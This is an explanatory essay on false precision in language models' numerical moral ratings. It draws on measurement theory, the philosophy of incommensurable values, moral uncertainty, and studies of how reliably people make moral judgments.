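# Spurious precision when AI models put numbers on moral judgments

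## What a moral score is and when its precision is spurious

Spurious precision, or false precision, means stating a number more finely than the judgment or evidence behind it supports. Someone who glances at a crowd and reports 1,037 people makes this mistake, and a chatbot can make it when it puts a number on a moral judgment. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how wrong it is to eat meat, from 0 to 10, and it answers 6.8. The decimal suggests that the chatbot had a basis for choosing 6.8 over 6.7 or 6.9. It is far from obvious what that basis could be, or what 6.8 would measure.

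Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, produce scores of this kind on request. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, asked two small models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to rate the wrongness of ten acts, including killing, cheating and breaking the law, from 0 to 100. They told the models to reply with only the number. Of the 12,000 replies, 11,898 contained only a number, 44 gave a rating surrounded by cautious prose, and 58 contained no usable rating. The instruction strongly favored a bare score, meaning a single number without its standard, its range or the disagreement behind it. The result therefore shows how easily a user can get a bare score, but not how often models give one without being asked for it.

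### Four readings of 6.8

Most people who ask the meat question presumably want a degree of wrongness. On that reading eating meat is worse than an act at 5 and not as bad as an act at 9. (Philosophers dispute whether wrongness comes in amounts that numbers can capture.)

But 6.8 might instead be a measure of confidence, meaning a 68% chance that eating meat is wrong at all. Degree and confidence can easily differ. One person is nearly certain that eating meat is a minor wrong, on a par with breaking a lunch date. Another thinks it is probably harmless but sees a one in five chance that it is among the worst things humans do. If each had to give a single figure from 0 to 10, both might say 2.

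Language models add to the confusion because their internal probabilities look like confidence, and people can mistake them for a measure of how wrong something is. Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave 17 models 1,003 everyday remarks about using animals and asked them to label each one morally wrong or morally acceptable. The models labeled remarks about meat as wrong 28% of the time. Where the researchers could see the probability behind a label, it was usually near 100%. That probability measures how strongly a model favors one word over another, so a model could put 99% on "wrong" even for a trivial fault.

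A score can also be a forecast of what people would say. For example, *EvalMORAAL* (2025) averaged five model scores between −1 and 1 for each pairing of a country and a moral topic, then compared the average with results from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. We can check such a forecast against people's actual answers. If a country's adults average 6.8 on the question about meat, then 6.8 is the right forecast, decimal included, but it doesn't show whether those adults are right.

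The most deflationary reading of 6.8 is that it summarizes how the model tends to answer. Models favor some numbers regardless of the subject. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) computed the exact probability that openly downloadable models attach to each number when a prompt asks for a random integer. Among models with instruction training (the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant), 7 was the most likely pick between 1 and 10 in 28 of 33 test conditions. When the range went up to 100, the same models almost never picked a multiple of ten. This habit may not explain every 7 in a moral score, since a moral question, unlike a request for a random number, gives the model something to respond to. A closer parallel comes from psychiatry. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) studied models scoring people on a depression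 questionnaire, and its title states its finding. If the same is true of moral scores, 6.8 reflects the chatbot more than the ethics of meat.

### How a model produces a number

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its basic operation is to take the text so far and assign a probability to every token that could come next. Software then picks one, either the likeliest or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of 6.8 typically takes several rounds: a 6, a point, an 8, and then a token that ends the reply. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

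P(6.8) = P("6") × P("." after "6") × P("8" after "6.") × P(stop after "6.8")

Ansari uses the same formula for whole numbers. The last factor distinguishes answers that begin with the same digit. Without it, some of the probability of 6.8 would count toward 6.

This procedure doesn't require the model to weigh animal suffering against human pleasure. The model can output an 8 because 8 is a likely next word in that context. But some weighing may still happen in the large internal computation that produces the probabilities. There is decent evidence that at least some of the confidence levels models state reflect something real inside the model. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside a model, mainly Google's Gemma 3 27B, when it answers trivia questions and then states how sure it is. They found a confidence signal just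 after the answer, before the model states its confidence. When they copied that signal from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence dropped, although the question and answer stayed the same. The signal also held information that the raw token probabilities did not. But trivia questions have right answers, and the experiment doesn't show whether moral scores reflect a comparable signal.

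Researchers often want a finer number than the one a model prints. They can ask many times and average the answers, or weight each possible answer by its probability. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked models to rate their own happiness from 0 to 9, and they give a case where the model prints 5 and the weighted figure is 5.29. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) applied both methods to moral ratings on a whole-number scale from 0, "not at all wrong", to 4, "extremely wrong". Kirgis weighted the three most likely answers where the provider disclosed probabilities and averaged ten separate replies where it did not.

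Such a decimal can mean very little. If a model puts 30% of its probability on 6, 60% on 7 and 10% on 8, the weighted average is 0.3 × 6 + 0.6 × 7 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.8. A model that puts 32% on 0 and 68% on 10 also averages 6.8, though it would only ever print 0 (full acquittal) or 10 (full condemnation). In both cases the decimal comes from the averaging and reflects no new fact about animals or new moral consideration.

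The decimals do carry information about human preferences or about the model itself. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four models as LLM judges, which grade other texts. In 92 of 120 comparisons, the weighted average picked the text that people preferred more accurately than the single most likely score did. Martorell and Bianchi found that for three of four moods, the weighted average tracked their internal measure of the model's state better than the printed digit did. The decimals therefore help someone who reads the score as a forecast of people's preferences or as a tendency of the model, but they don't make it a more precise measure of how wrong something is.

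Asking a model to explain its score first does not clearly help either. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, explaining first narrowed the spread of GPT-4o's probabilities on one benchmark from about 10% of the scale to about 4%. Yet across the four judges, weighted scores matched human judgments better without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. Answers can cluster tightly just because the model has committed to one line of argument.

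The later digits of a score can also change when the same request is repeated. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), five identical requests to grade the same piece of research all returned a 3, but the weighted scores behind those grades ranged from 3.08 to 3.18.

### Scales, reliability, validity and calibration

The type of scale determines how a number can be used. On an ordinal scale, only the order is meaningful. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who beat whom but not by how much. On an interval scale, differences are meaningful too. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the point where water freezes. A ratio scale, such as weight, also has a true zero, so a 10-kilogram suitcase is twice as heavy as a 5-kilogram one.

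Averaging moral scores assumes at least an interval scale. If the scores only rank acts, we can widen the gap between 7 and 8 without changing the ranking, but doing so can change which of two acts has the higher average. Calling one act "twice as wrong" as another requires a ratio scale.

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or another rater makes it. A kitchen scale is reliable if it shows the same weight for the same bag of flour every time. Validity is how well a measurement captures what its users take it to measure. Even a perfectly reliable measurement can lack validity. For example, a tape measure gives the same hat size every morning, but hat size is a poor measure of intelligence.

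Calibration applies to confidence. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on seven in ten of the days for which she announced a 70% chance. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration differs from accuracy, since a predictor that always claims 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence never shows which answers are wrong. Checking calibration requires a confidence for each answer and a judgment of whether that answer was correct. There is no agreed correct answer about how wrong it is to eat meat, so confidence in any answer is hard to score.

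### Too fine, wrong, or slanted

If 3,000 people were actually in the crowd, "about a thousand" is badly wrong, but it isn't too precise. A careful counter who always overlooks children has a bias, meaning errors that lean in one direction, but may well be very reliable, getting the same low count each time. The report of 1,037 after a glance is spuriously precise even if it happens to be exactly right, because nobody can tell 1,037 people from 1,100 at a glance.

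The same three faults occur in moral scores and need different remedies. Rounding can reduce only spurious precision. Fourie and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini rated breaking the law as more wrong than killing, especially when the conversation implied that the user was, for instance, a judge or a debt collector. Rounding those scores to the nearest ten would not fix them, because their order is wrong. A model that scored every act against animals two points too low would be biased, and changing the number of decimals would not correct that either.

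How much to round the 6.8 depends on whether it describes the model's average answer or how wrong eating meat is. Suppose a researcher asks a model the meat question repeatedly, and its answers have a standard deviation of 1 point. The average of *n* independent answers then has a standard error of 1/√*n*, which is a tenth of a point for a hundred answers. That is precise enough to report "This model averages 6.8", but it doesn't justify "Eating meat is wrong to degree 6.8", because the answers are all evidence about the model, however many the researcher collects. Readers can't tell from a bare score which of the two claims is meant.

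### Contested questions and plain ones

A question about what is right, good or just is a contested normative question when informed people disagree about the answer and no agreed test can settle it. It must meet both conditions. People disagree about how many fish live in a lake, for example, but they could agree on a way to count them.

Eating meat meets both conditions. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 48% of those who answered the question on eating animals accepted or leaned toward the view that eating both animals and animal products is permissible. Another 26% leaned toward allowing only the products, such as milk and eggs, and 18% toward allowing neither. Philosophers do not represent people in general, but it would be hard to blame their disagreement on ignorance of the arguments.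 Evidence could settle parts of the dispute, such as how much a pig suffers on a given farm, but no test exists for how much that suffering should count against a human's interests. Majority opinion cannot serve as the test, just as capital punishment is not shown to be impermissible by the fact that 75% of the philosophers who answered the survey's question on it leaned toward that view.

Other moral questions have a plain answer. Torturing a child for amusement is wrong, and a model can justifiably rate it 10 out of 10, because the top of the scale only means "as wrong as this scale allows". The models that Fourie and colleagues tested came close to the top of the scale on killing, where Gemini's ratings averaged 99.5 out of 100. They mostly hedged or refused to answer on more disputable acts, such as breaking the law or restricting someone's freedom. But even a plain verdict doesn't justify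 decimals, because nobody could defend rating one atrocity 9.7 and another 9.6.

Instead of answering the meat question with 6.8, a model can refuse to give the requested score, with or without a fuller answer in words. It can hedge by adding words that mark the answer as uncertain or disputed, as in "6.8, though many people would disagree". Or it can give a qualified score, which is a number together with the standard it applies, its range, or the way it changes under other assumptions. For example, the score might be 1 or 2 if only human interests count, and 7 to 9 if a pig's pain counts as much as the same pain in a person. Any of these responses can still be flawed. A refusal may withhold a comparison that the user could have used, and the hedge in the example still gives a score to one decimal place. A qualified score can contain two spuriously precise numbers, such as 1.4 on one view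 and 8.3 on the other.

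## Whether moral judgments can carry numbers

A wrongness score of 6.8 for eating meat makes sense only if wrongness has a structure that numbers can describe. Scientists in the 1930s had a similar argument about sensation. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether sensation could be measured, and its 19 members ended up about as divided as they began. One member held that a law relating sensations to physical stimuli was meaningless until someone explained what adding two sensations means. Stevens (1946) replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that there are several kinds of measurement and not all of them depend on addition.

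### Changing the labels

Stevens defines measurement as assigning numerals to things by a rule, and the rule determines which other numerals we could have used instead. We can change weights only by multiplying them by a constant, as in converting kilograms to pounds. We can also add a constant to temperatures, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. On an ordinal scale, we can make any change that keeps the order. A statistic suits a scale only if it stays valid under every change the scale allows.

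Stevens proposed this test for statistics, but it also applies to statements. If a claim about scores is true under one permitted labeling and false under another, it depends on the labels, and we learn nothing from it about the things scored.

Suppose three people judge two policies on a form with the options "poor", "decent" and "excellent", which the form's designer has numbered 2, 3 and 6. Policy A receives 2, 2 and 6, and policy B receives 3, 3 and 3. A has the higher average, 3.33 against 3. If the designer had numbered "excellent" 4 instead, the order of the options and everyone's opinions would be the same, but A's average would be 2.67, below B's. "A is better on average" is true only if the step from decent to excellent is more than twice the step from poor to decent, and the form doesn't measure either step. Under both numberings, B has the higher median, 3 against 2, and two of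 the three people rated B higher.

The same test applies to the 6.8. Squaring every score from 0 to 10 and dividing by ten keeps the ends of the scale and the ranking of acts the same, but changes 6.8 to 4.6. If acts only have an order of wrongness, the two numbers are equally good. The decimal could still be useful, since a reader who sees meat at 6.8 and leather at 6.7 learns that meat ranks as worse, but the reader can't learn from the scores that the two are close.

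Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists used were, strictly speaking, ordinal, but that averaging them often led to "fruitful results" anyway. The error from averaging depends on how unequal a scale's steps are, so it is small when they are nearly equal. Researchers who average people's moral ratings can offer the same excuse, but they need some reason to believe the steps are nearly equal.

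Stevens counted the loudness scale as a ratio scale because experimenters had built it by asking listeners to judge the ratio between the loudness of two tones. Someone could similarly ask people to name an act twice as bad as shoplifting. Consistent answers would yield a scale of how wrong those people find various acts, but would not establish whether the acts really are that wrong.

### Numbers from gambles

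Another way to compare differences uses risk. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a person's preferences among gambles can fix an interval scale, provided that the preferences meet four conditions, or axioms:

- *Completeness*: of any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
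- *Independence*: mixing two prospects with the same third one, at the same odds, doesn't reverse the preference between them.

For such a person there is a utility function *u* for which a gamble's value is the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

u(A with probability p, otherwise C) = p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(C)

Only the zero point and the size of the unit remain a free choice, as with temperature.

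*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) applies the theorem to moral theories. On one form of utilitarianism, saving one person for certain may be exactly as good as a coin flip between saving nobody and saving two others. The difference in value between saving nobody and saving one person then equals the difference between saving one and saving two, so the theory has meaningful differences in value as well as a ranking.

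The theorem would give 6.8 an exact meaning. If 0 is a blameless act and 10 is torturing a child for amusement, a meat dinner scores 6.8 when it is as wrong as running a 68% risk of torturing a child for amusement. A person who put the matching risk at one in a million would have to score the dinner 0.00001. Hardly anyone who answers 6.8 believes the matching risk is 68%, so ordinary ratings from 0 to 10 are clearly not utilities of this kind.

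The theorem also gives no reason to think that a moral judge meets its conditions. Many people violate the independence condition in the Allais paradox. They prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, and no utility function fits both choices. MacAskill and colleagues point out that moral theories built to match common sense may violate the axioms for the same reason.

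They also think that Kant's ethics violates continuity. Kant ranked murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but on their reading it makes no sense to ask, even roughly, whether the first gap is larger than the second. A Kantian of this sort can therefore rank acts but can't meaningfully average their values. The same conditions apply when researchers fit utilities to a language model's choices.

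### When neither option is better

Philosophers of value have attacked the first axiom, completeness, the hardest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes an example from Joseph Raz, in which a person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, a slight improvement to the legal career, such as a small raise, would make it better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to.

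Chang (2002) calls this the small-improvement argument in *The Possibility of Parity*. Moral cases can have the same form. Someone might think breaking a promise to a friend is neither better nor worse than causing a stranger some pain, and still think so after learning the pain would last a minute longer.

If this judgment is right, single numbers cannot represent it. When neither career has a higher number, both must have the same one, say 7. The legal career with the raise must then have a number above 7, which would make it better than the musical career, and the argument denies that it is. This problem is more basic than Stevens's worry about averages. Rabinowicz points out in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* that even an ordinal scale is unavailable in such cases.

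Raz concluded that the two careers are incomparable. A person can still rank the legal career with the raise above the same career without it, but there is no overall score for both careers. If the wrongness of eating meat likewise combined considerations with no common measure, the right response to a request for a score would be not to give one.

Someone could object that one career is better and we just can't tell which. Chang replies with a case about your own taste, where ignorance seems unlikely. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and find neither tastier. A slightly more fragrant tea would be tastier than the first tea, but still not tastier than the coffee. The reply works less well for moral questions, where nobody has the authority they have over their own taste. For those, Chang relies on a hiring committee that has studied two philosophers' work exhaustively and judges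 neither more talented. The committee has some justification for its verdict, but it could be wrong.

Chang also thinks that Raz was too quick to call things incomparable. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, but they don't seem equally creative either. Chang imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect, running from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one called Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. If one small step in a single respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then Mozart is comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo. Chang concludes that two things can compare in a fourth way, besides better, worse and equal, which is to be "on a par".

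This argument looks a lot like the old puzzle in which losing one hair never makes a man bald. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable" just as the puzzle exploits the vagueness of "bald". Parity may still exist, but the line of sculptors is weak evidence for it.

Derek Parfit kept the three familiar relations of better, worse and equally good, but held that they can be imprecise. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, a poet and a novelist compete for a prize, and neither is worse than the other. A second poet is slightly better than the first, yet it doesn't follow that she is better than the novelist. Parfit called this imprecision "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts", rather than a gap in our knowledge or a defect in our words. If he is right, even a perfectly informed judge would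 have no basis for the decimal in a score of 6.8. Under either parity or imprecise equality, a judge can still compare the options and choose between them, but neither relation supplies a number.

### Whether the cases are only vague

John Broome explains hard comparisons more simply in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*. He argues that they arise because "better" is vague, like "red". Some purplish colors are neither definitely redder than a certain orange nor definitely not redder. We could draw the line at various places, and a claim is definitely true only if it is true wherever we draw it. Broome holds that "the legal career is better" is neither true nor false, whereas Raz and Chang hold that it is false.

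Broome once based this view on a general principle about comparisons, but now concedes that the principle has counterexamples. A newer argument uses the case of a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in occupied France, who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French forces in Britain. In Broome's version, the student turns down a fairly safe route to Britain one day and decides to stay. The next day only a more dangerous route is open, and he takes it, which is definitely worse than taking the safer route would have been.

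If staying is strictly neither better than, worse than, nor equal to either journey, then neither of his choices was wrong. If the comparison is vague instead, then wherever we draw the line, either the safe journey was better than staying or the dangerous one was worse. So one of his choices was definitely wrong, although there is no answer to which.

That is a neat result, but it will persuade only those who feel that the student must have made a mistake. Broome himself once thought that the student might not have made one. People change their minds, and two choices that are each permissible can together lead to a bad outcome. Rabinowicz also doubts that vagueness rules out genuine incommensurability, and offers a formal model that includes both.

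Of the four views, Broome's is the most compatible with ranking acts, because every way of drawing the line yields a complete order of them. Numbers could represent each order, though differences between the numbers would need a further justification, such as the one from gambles. But there are many such orders, and if 6.8 fits one and 5.9 fits another, reporting only 6.8 hides an arbitrary choice.

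### Whether a range is enough

One compromise is to replace a score of 6.8 with a range such as "5 to 8". *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (Chang 2005) examines whether ranges can represent options that are on a par. The philosopher Joshua Gert had proposed that one option is better than another only if its whole range is higher.

Gert's rule can't accommodate small improvements. If the legal career has a range of 4 to 8 and the musical career has a range of 5 to 7, the ranges overlap, so neither career is better. A small raise makes the legal career better than it was, so by the rule its new range must lie entirely above 8. That range is also entirely above the musical career's, so the small raise makes the legal career better than the musical one.

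Chang shows that, on some plausible assumptions, only one rule allows parity. Under that rule, one option is better than another if neither end of its range is lower and at least one end is higher, and two options are on a par if one range extends beyond the other at both ends. The raise can then move the legal career's range from 4–8 to 4.1–8.1, which makes it better than before but still on a par with the option rated 5–7.

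The improved rule fails once there are three options. Chang supposes that apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par in tastiness. It seems possible that a blend of any two is tastier than either ingredient but not tastier than the third juice. If apple is given the range 1 to 9, orange 2 to 8 and pineapple 3 to 7, a blend that beats both apple and pineapple must have a top of at least 9 and a bottom of at least 3, so it also beats orange. Other numbers don't help, because whatever beats the widest and the narrowest of three nested ranges also beats the one in between.

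Ranges fail here because they still place everything on a single scale and only make each position less exact, while the juices differ in more than one way. A set of complete rankings can represent the juices, because one ranking can place pineapple above the apple-orange blend while another places orange above the apple-pineapple blend. Broome's different ways of drawing the line form such a set. So do the preferences that a reasonable person may have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rabinowicz understands parity in terms of these preferences, so that two things are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one.

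Moral scores can lose information in the same way. Suppose meat scores 2 and leather 1 if only human interests count, and meat scores 8 and leather 7 if animal pain counts fully. Meat is worse on both standards, but someone who sees only the ranges "2 to 8" and "1 to 7" might well think the two are nearly tied. Stating the score under each standard avoids this. And if vagueness makes 6.8 arbitrary, it probably makes the ends of a range arbitrary too, because the vague zone doesn't begin at an exact score.

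### The case for using numbers anyway

People have to decide what to eat and whom to treat before philosophers settle any of this, but some of these decisions are still easy. MacAskill and colleagues describe Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, but that it might. She can tell without numbers that she should order the risotto, because it is the better choice if animal welfare has moral value and no worse if it doesn't.

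In their harder example, a doctor named Susan can give a medicine to a human patient, give it to a chimpanzee, or split it so that each benefits partially. She is 50% confident that the chimpanzee's welfare has no moral value and 50% confident that it has a lot. Giving either patient all of it is permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. Splitting it is slightly wrong on both views but still looks like the sensible choice. A rule of following the most probable theory could never recommend splitting.

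MacAskill and colleagues explain this by treating moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. They weight an option's "choiceworthiness" on each theory, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing it, by the person's credence in that theory (how likely she thinks it is to be true):

expected choiceworthiness of A = the sum, over all theories, of credence in the theory × choiceworthiness of A on that theory

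In Susan's case, if a slight wrong counts as 1 and an extreme wrong as 10, giving either patient everything has an expected wrongness of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, and splitting has an expected wrongness of 1. Splitting is the better choice whenever a slight wrong is less than half as bad as an extreme one, so the exact figures hardly matter. The argument is convincing partly because it needs so little precision. MacAskill and colleagues write that nothing in the book depends on exact credences.

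Mathematical claims are necessarily true or necessarily false, but people can still reasonably assign them probabilities. Someone who has never computed the thousandth decimal digit of π, for example, can reasonably pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is 7. The same can hold for moral theories, which are presumably also necessarily true or necessarily false, though some people find it odd to assign them probabilities for that reason.

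A score of 6.8 might come from averaging the scores of different moral views, weighted by credence. If a person gives 20% credence to a view on which eating meat scores 2, and 80% to a view on which it scores 8, the expected score is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8. Someone who sees these inputs can dispute each of them. The result also depends on a point being worth the same on both views. If a point on the second view is worth only half a point on the first, the expected score drops to 3.6.

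Finding a common unit for two moral theories can be very hard. A theory of rights forbids killing one person to save fifty, while utilitarianism requires it, and MacAskill and colleagues admit that there is no intuitive answer to which theory has more at stake. They argue that such comparisons are often possible and propose substitutes for when they aren't. If both theories have interval scales, MacAskill and colleagues stretch or shrink the scales until the scores are equally spread out. If the theories only rank options, they use the Borda rule, a voting method that scores an option by how many of the others it beats and how many beat it. A Borda score can help someone choose from a fixed set of options, but it can change when the set changes, so it doesn't measure how wrong an act is in itself.

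Theories with gaps in their rankings are even harder to handle. Suppose someone is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.01% to a view on which benefits to different people can never be compared. If one option counts as better only when it wins however we fill the gaps, she could not even conclude that saving a hundred lives is better than preventing someone else's headache. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this by equalizing the spread of the scores again. That seems sensible, but the result then depends on a convention for combining theories, which a reader would need to know.

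Health economists have a more practical defense of numbers, which is that they let other people check a trade-off. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in worse health as less. If people regard ten years with some condition as equal to six healthy years, a year with that condition gets a weight of 0.6. A treatment that gives a patient ten such years then yields 6 QALYs and beats one that gives five healthy years. A critic who puts the weight at 0.4 would get 4 QALYs and choose the other treatment, and both sides can see that the choice depends on whether the weight is above 0.5. A critic couldn't check this if a committee made the same trade-off but wrote only that it had "balanced length and quality of life".

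Defenders of cost-benefit analysis make a similar argument. Suppose a transport ministry pays for a crash barrier that costs $2 million per life saved and rejects another that costs $20 million. If the two projects are otherwise alike, the ministry has in effect priced a life somewhere between those figures, even if no official wrote a price down.

Raz would answer that refusing to name a price can itself be part of valuing something. In his example, again from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person is offered a lot of money to leave their spouse for a month and is indignant. Raz thinks this is because being capable of that kind of companionship partly consists in refusing to trade it for money, not because companionship is worth more than the sum. A ministry with a limited budget can't avoid such trade-offs so easily, but its weights may still impose an answer where none exists.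 Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, mention the question of whether deafness or muteness leaves a person in worse health. A table of QALY weights has to rank one above the other or make them equal, and if the two are on a par, all three of those weightings are wrong.

The transparency defense works for QALYs because anyone can look up the 0.6, learn which question produced it and argue for 0.4 instead. It doesn't support a bare 6.8, because readers can't see the weights behind that number any more than they can see those behind the committee's vague sentence.

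## How reliable people's moral ratings are

Even if wrongness has a structure that numbers can describe, a judge still has to report it consistently. People are the natural comparison for language models because psychologists have collected human moral ratings for decades. Psychologists check whether one person gives the same rating twice (test-retest reliability) and whether different people give the same rating (inter-rater reliability). People are less consistent with themselves than many of them would expect, and how much they agree with each other depends heavily on the scale.

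### The same person a week later

Most of the direct evidence concerns sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone must sacrifice one thing of value to save another. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, Helzer and colleagues (2017) asked 122 adults whether each of five such actions was appropriate, yes or no, in two sessions at least eight days apart. Participants' average answers in the two sessions correlated at 0.66, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Helzer and colleagues called the judgments "highly consistent".

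People's ratings look less reliable on a finer scale. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to rate six dilemmas from 1, "definitely should do it", to 7, "definitely should not do it", and to rate them again six to eight days later. They changed the characters' names in between to make the stories harder to recognize. The average correlation was again 0.66. But 49% of the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average, and 14% crossed the midpoint, meaning the person switched sides. Over half the participants switched sides on at least one dilemma, and only 5% repeated all six ratings.

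The correlation and the percentages describe the same answers. A correlation shows whether people keep their positions relative to one another, so it depends on how far apart they were to begin with. When people nearly agree about a case, small wobbles can scramble their order and drag the correlation down. The dilemma called Transplant had the fewest changed ratings, 30%, but a correlation of only 0.61. Footbridge had a correlation of 0.72 although 48% of its ratings changed. A correlation of 0.66 is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular person will repeat a particular rating. (The match between the two studies is also partly a coincidence, since Helzer and colleagues correlated averages of five answers, and averaging cancels some of the wobble.)

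Changing a moral judgment is reasonable if the person has found a better argument. To test whether such reasoning explained the changes in ratings, the third round of *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* brought back 241 of the participants after another week. Reasoned changes should last, but a rating that had changed in the first week had about three times the odds of changing again in the second. Some participants reported changing their minds after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, but this accounted for only about 17% of the first week's changes. Scores on tests of open-minded and reflective thinking also did not predict whose ratings would change. People may sometimes reconsider without remembering it, but most of the changes look like noise.

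Only weak evidence suggests that people's moral ratings are steadier on other questions than on dilemmas about killing one person to save five, even though those dilemmas are unusually hard. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren compared dilemma judgments with answers to two general moral questionnaires and found them similarly stable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong collected retest correlations from earlier work, which range from 0.44 for an interview about moral reasoning to 0.82 for questionnaire items about purity.

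Landy, Lemli and colleagues, in *Moral preference reversals*, ran six studies with 719 people in total and found that which of two acts people judged worse could depend on how they were asked. This matters for people who want to build AI systems around human moral preferences. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* points out that the surveys that collect those preferences almost always ask each person only once, and a single answer can't show whether the person would repeat it.

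### The error in a single rating

Psychologists have a standard way to turn reliability into a margin of error. They treat each rating as a true score plus random error. The "true score" is the average rating the person would give over many independent askings, so it need not be morally correct. Reliability is then the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences in true scores, and the remaining share, 1 − reliability, comes from error. Taking the square root converts variance back into points on the scale:

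standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

Suppose ratings on a 7-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 and a reliability of 0.75. The standard error of measurement is then 1.5 × √(1 − 0.75) = 0.75 points, and a 95% band extends about twice that, or 1.5 points, to each side. If someone answers 5, their true score could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5, just below neutral, to 6.5, close to the maximum.

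The difference between two ratings is even less certain, because both contain error. Its standard error is √2 × 0.75, or about 1.1 points, so a person's rating could change by two points from one week to the next even if their view stayed the same.

The error band of 1.5 points either way on a scale from 1 to 7 is equivalent to 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, because the first scale spans six points and the second spans ten. With this much error, a person who rates the wrongness of eating meat at 6.8 out of 10 could have a true score from about 4 to 9.

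The dilemma ratings were probably less reliable than this example. We can estimate their error from the changes that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong report. About half the ratings did not change, and the others changed by 1.93 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.28. The typical (root-mean-square) change was therefore about 1.6 points, and dividing by √2 gives a standard error of about 1.1. This puts the 95% band at roughly 2.2 points each way, on a scale that spans only six points.

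These bands average over people whose ratings are steady and people whose ratings vary. Someone who is certain that a surgeon must not kill a patient for organs will presumably answer 7 every time, so a band of two points is too wide for that person. A person who is torn might answer 2 one week and 6 the next.

### Shared outrage and erratic dollars

Research on punitive damages provides evidence on how much people agree in their moral judgments. American juries can award these damages to punish a defendant, on top of compensating the victim. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) presented personal injury cases to people eligible for jury service and collected three kinds of judgment: how outrageous the defendant's actions were, how severe the punishment should be, and how many dollars the defendant should pay.

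The outrage and punishment scales had an upper limit, but the dollar scale did not. In *The outrage heuristic* (2024), which looks back on this experiment and the ones that followed, Sunstein describes the outrage scale as running from 0 ("completely acceptable") to 6 ("absolutely outrageous"). The punishment scale ran from no punishment to extremely severe punishment.

The researchers wanted to know whether a case's outcome would depend on which jury heard it. They used a computer to sort individual respondents into "statistical juries" of six or twelve and took each group's median answer as its verdict. One group's rating of outrage or punishment predicted another group's rating of the same case well. It made little difference whether a group consisted of men or women, rich or poor people, or white or African American people.

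The dollar verdicts varied widely. In Sunstein's illustration, a group that rates a defendant's conduct 4 might award $500,000, $2 million or $10 million, and a group that rates it 6 might award $1 million, $10 million or $100 million. One defendant could therefore pay ten times as much as another for conduct that everyone considers less bad. Kahneman and colleagues found that awards depended strongly on how badly the victim was harmed and how large the defendant's firm was, so they weren't pure noise. But the differences between groups did not follow demographic lines.

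Kahneman attributed jurors' disagreement to having to assign numbers "without a modulus", a reference point that fixes which number goes with a known case. People who rate the brightness of lights or the loudness of noises disagree in the same way when the scale has no upper limit and they have no modulus. They agree much more once they are given one.

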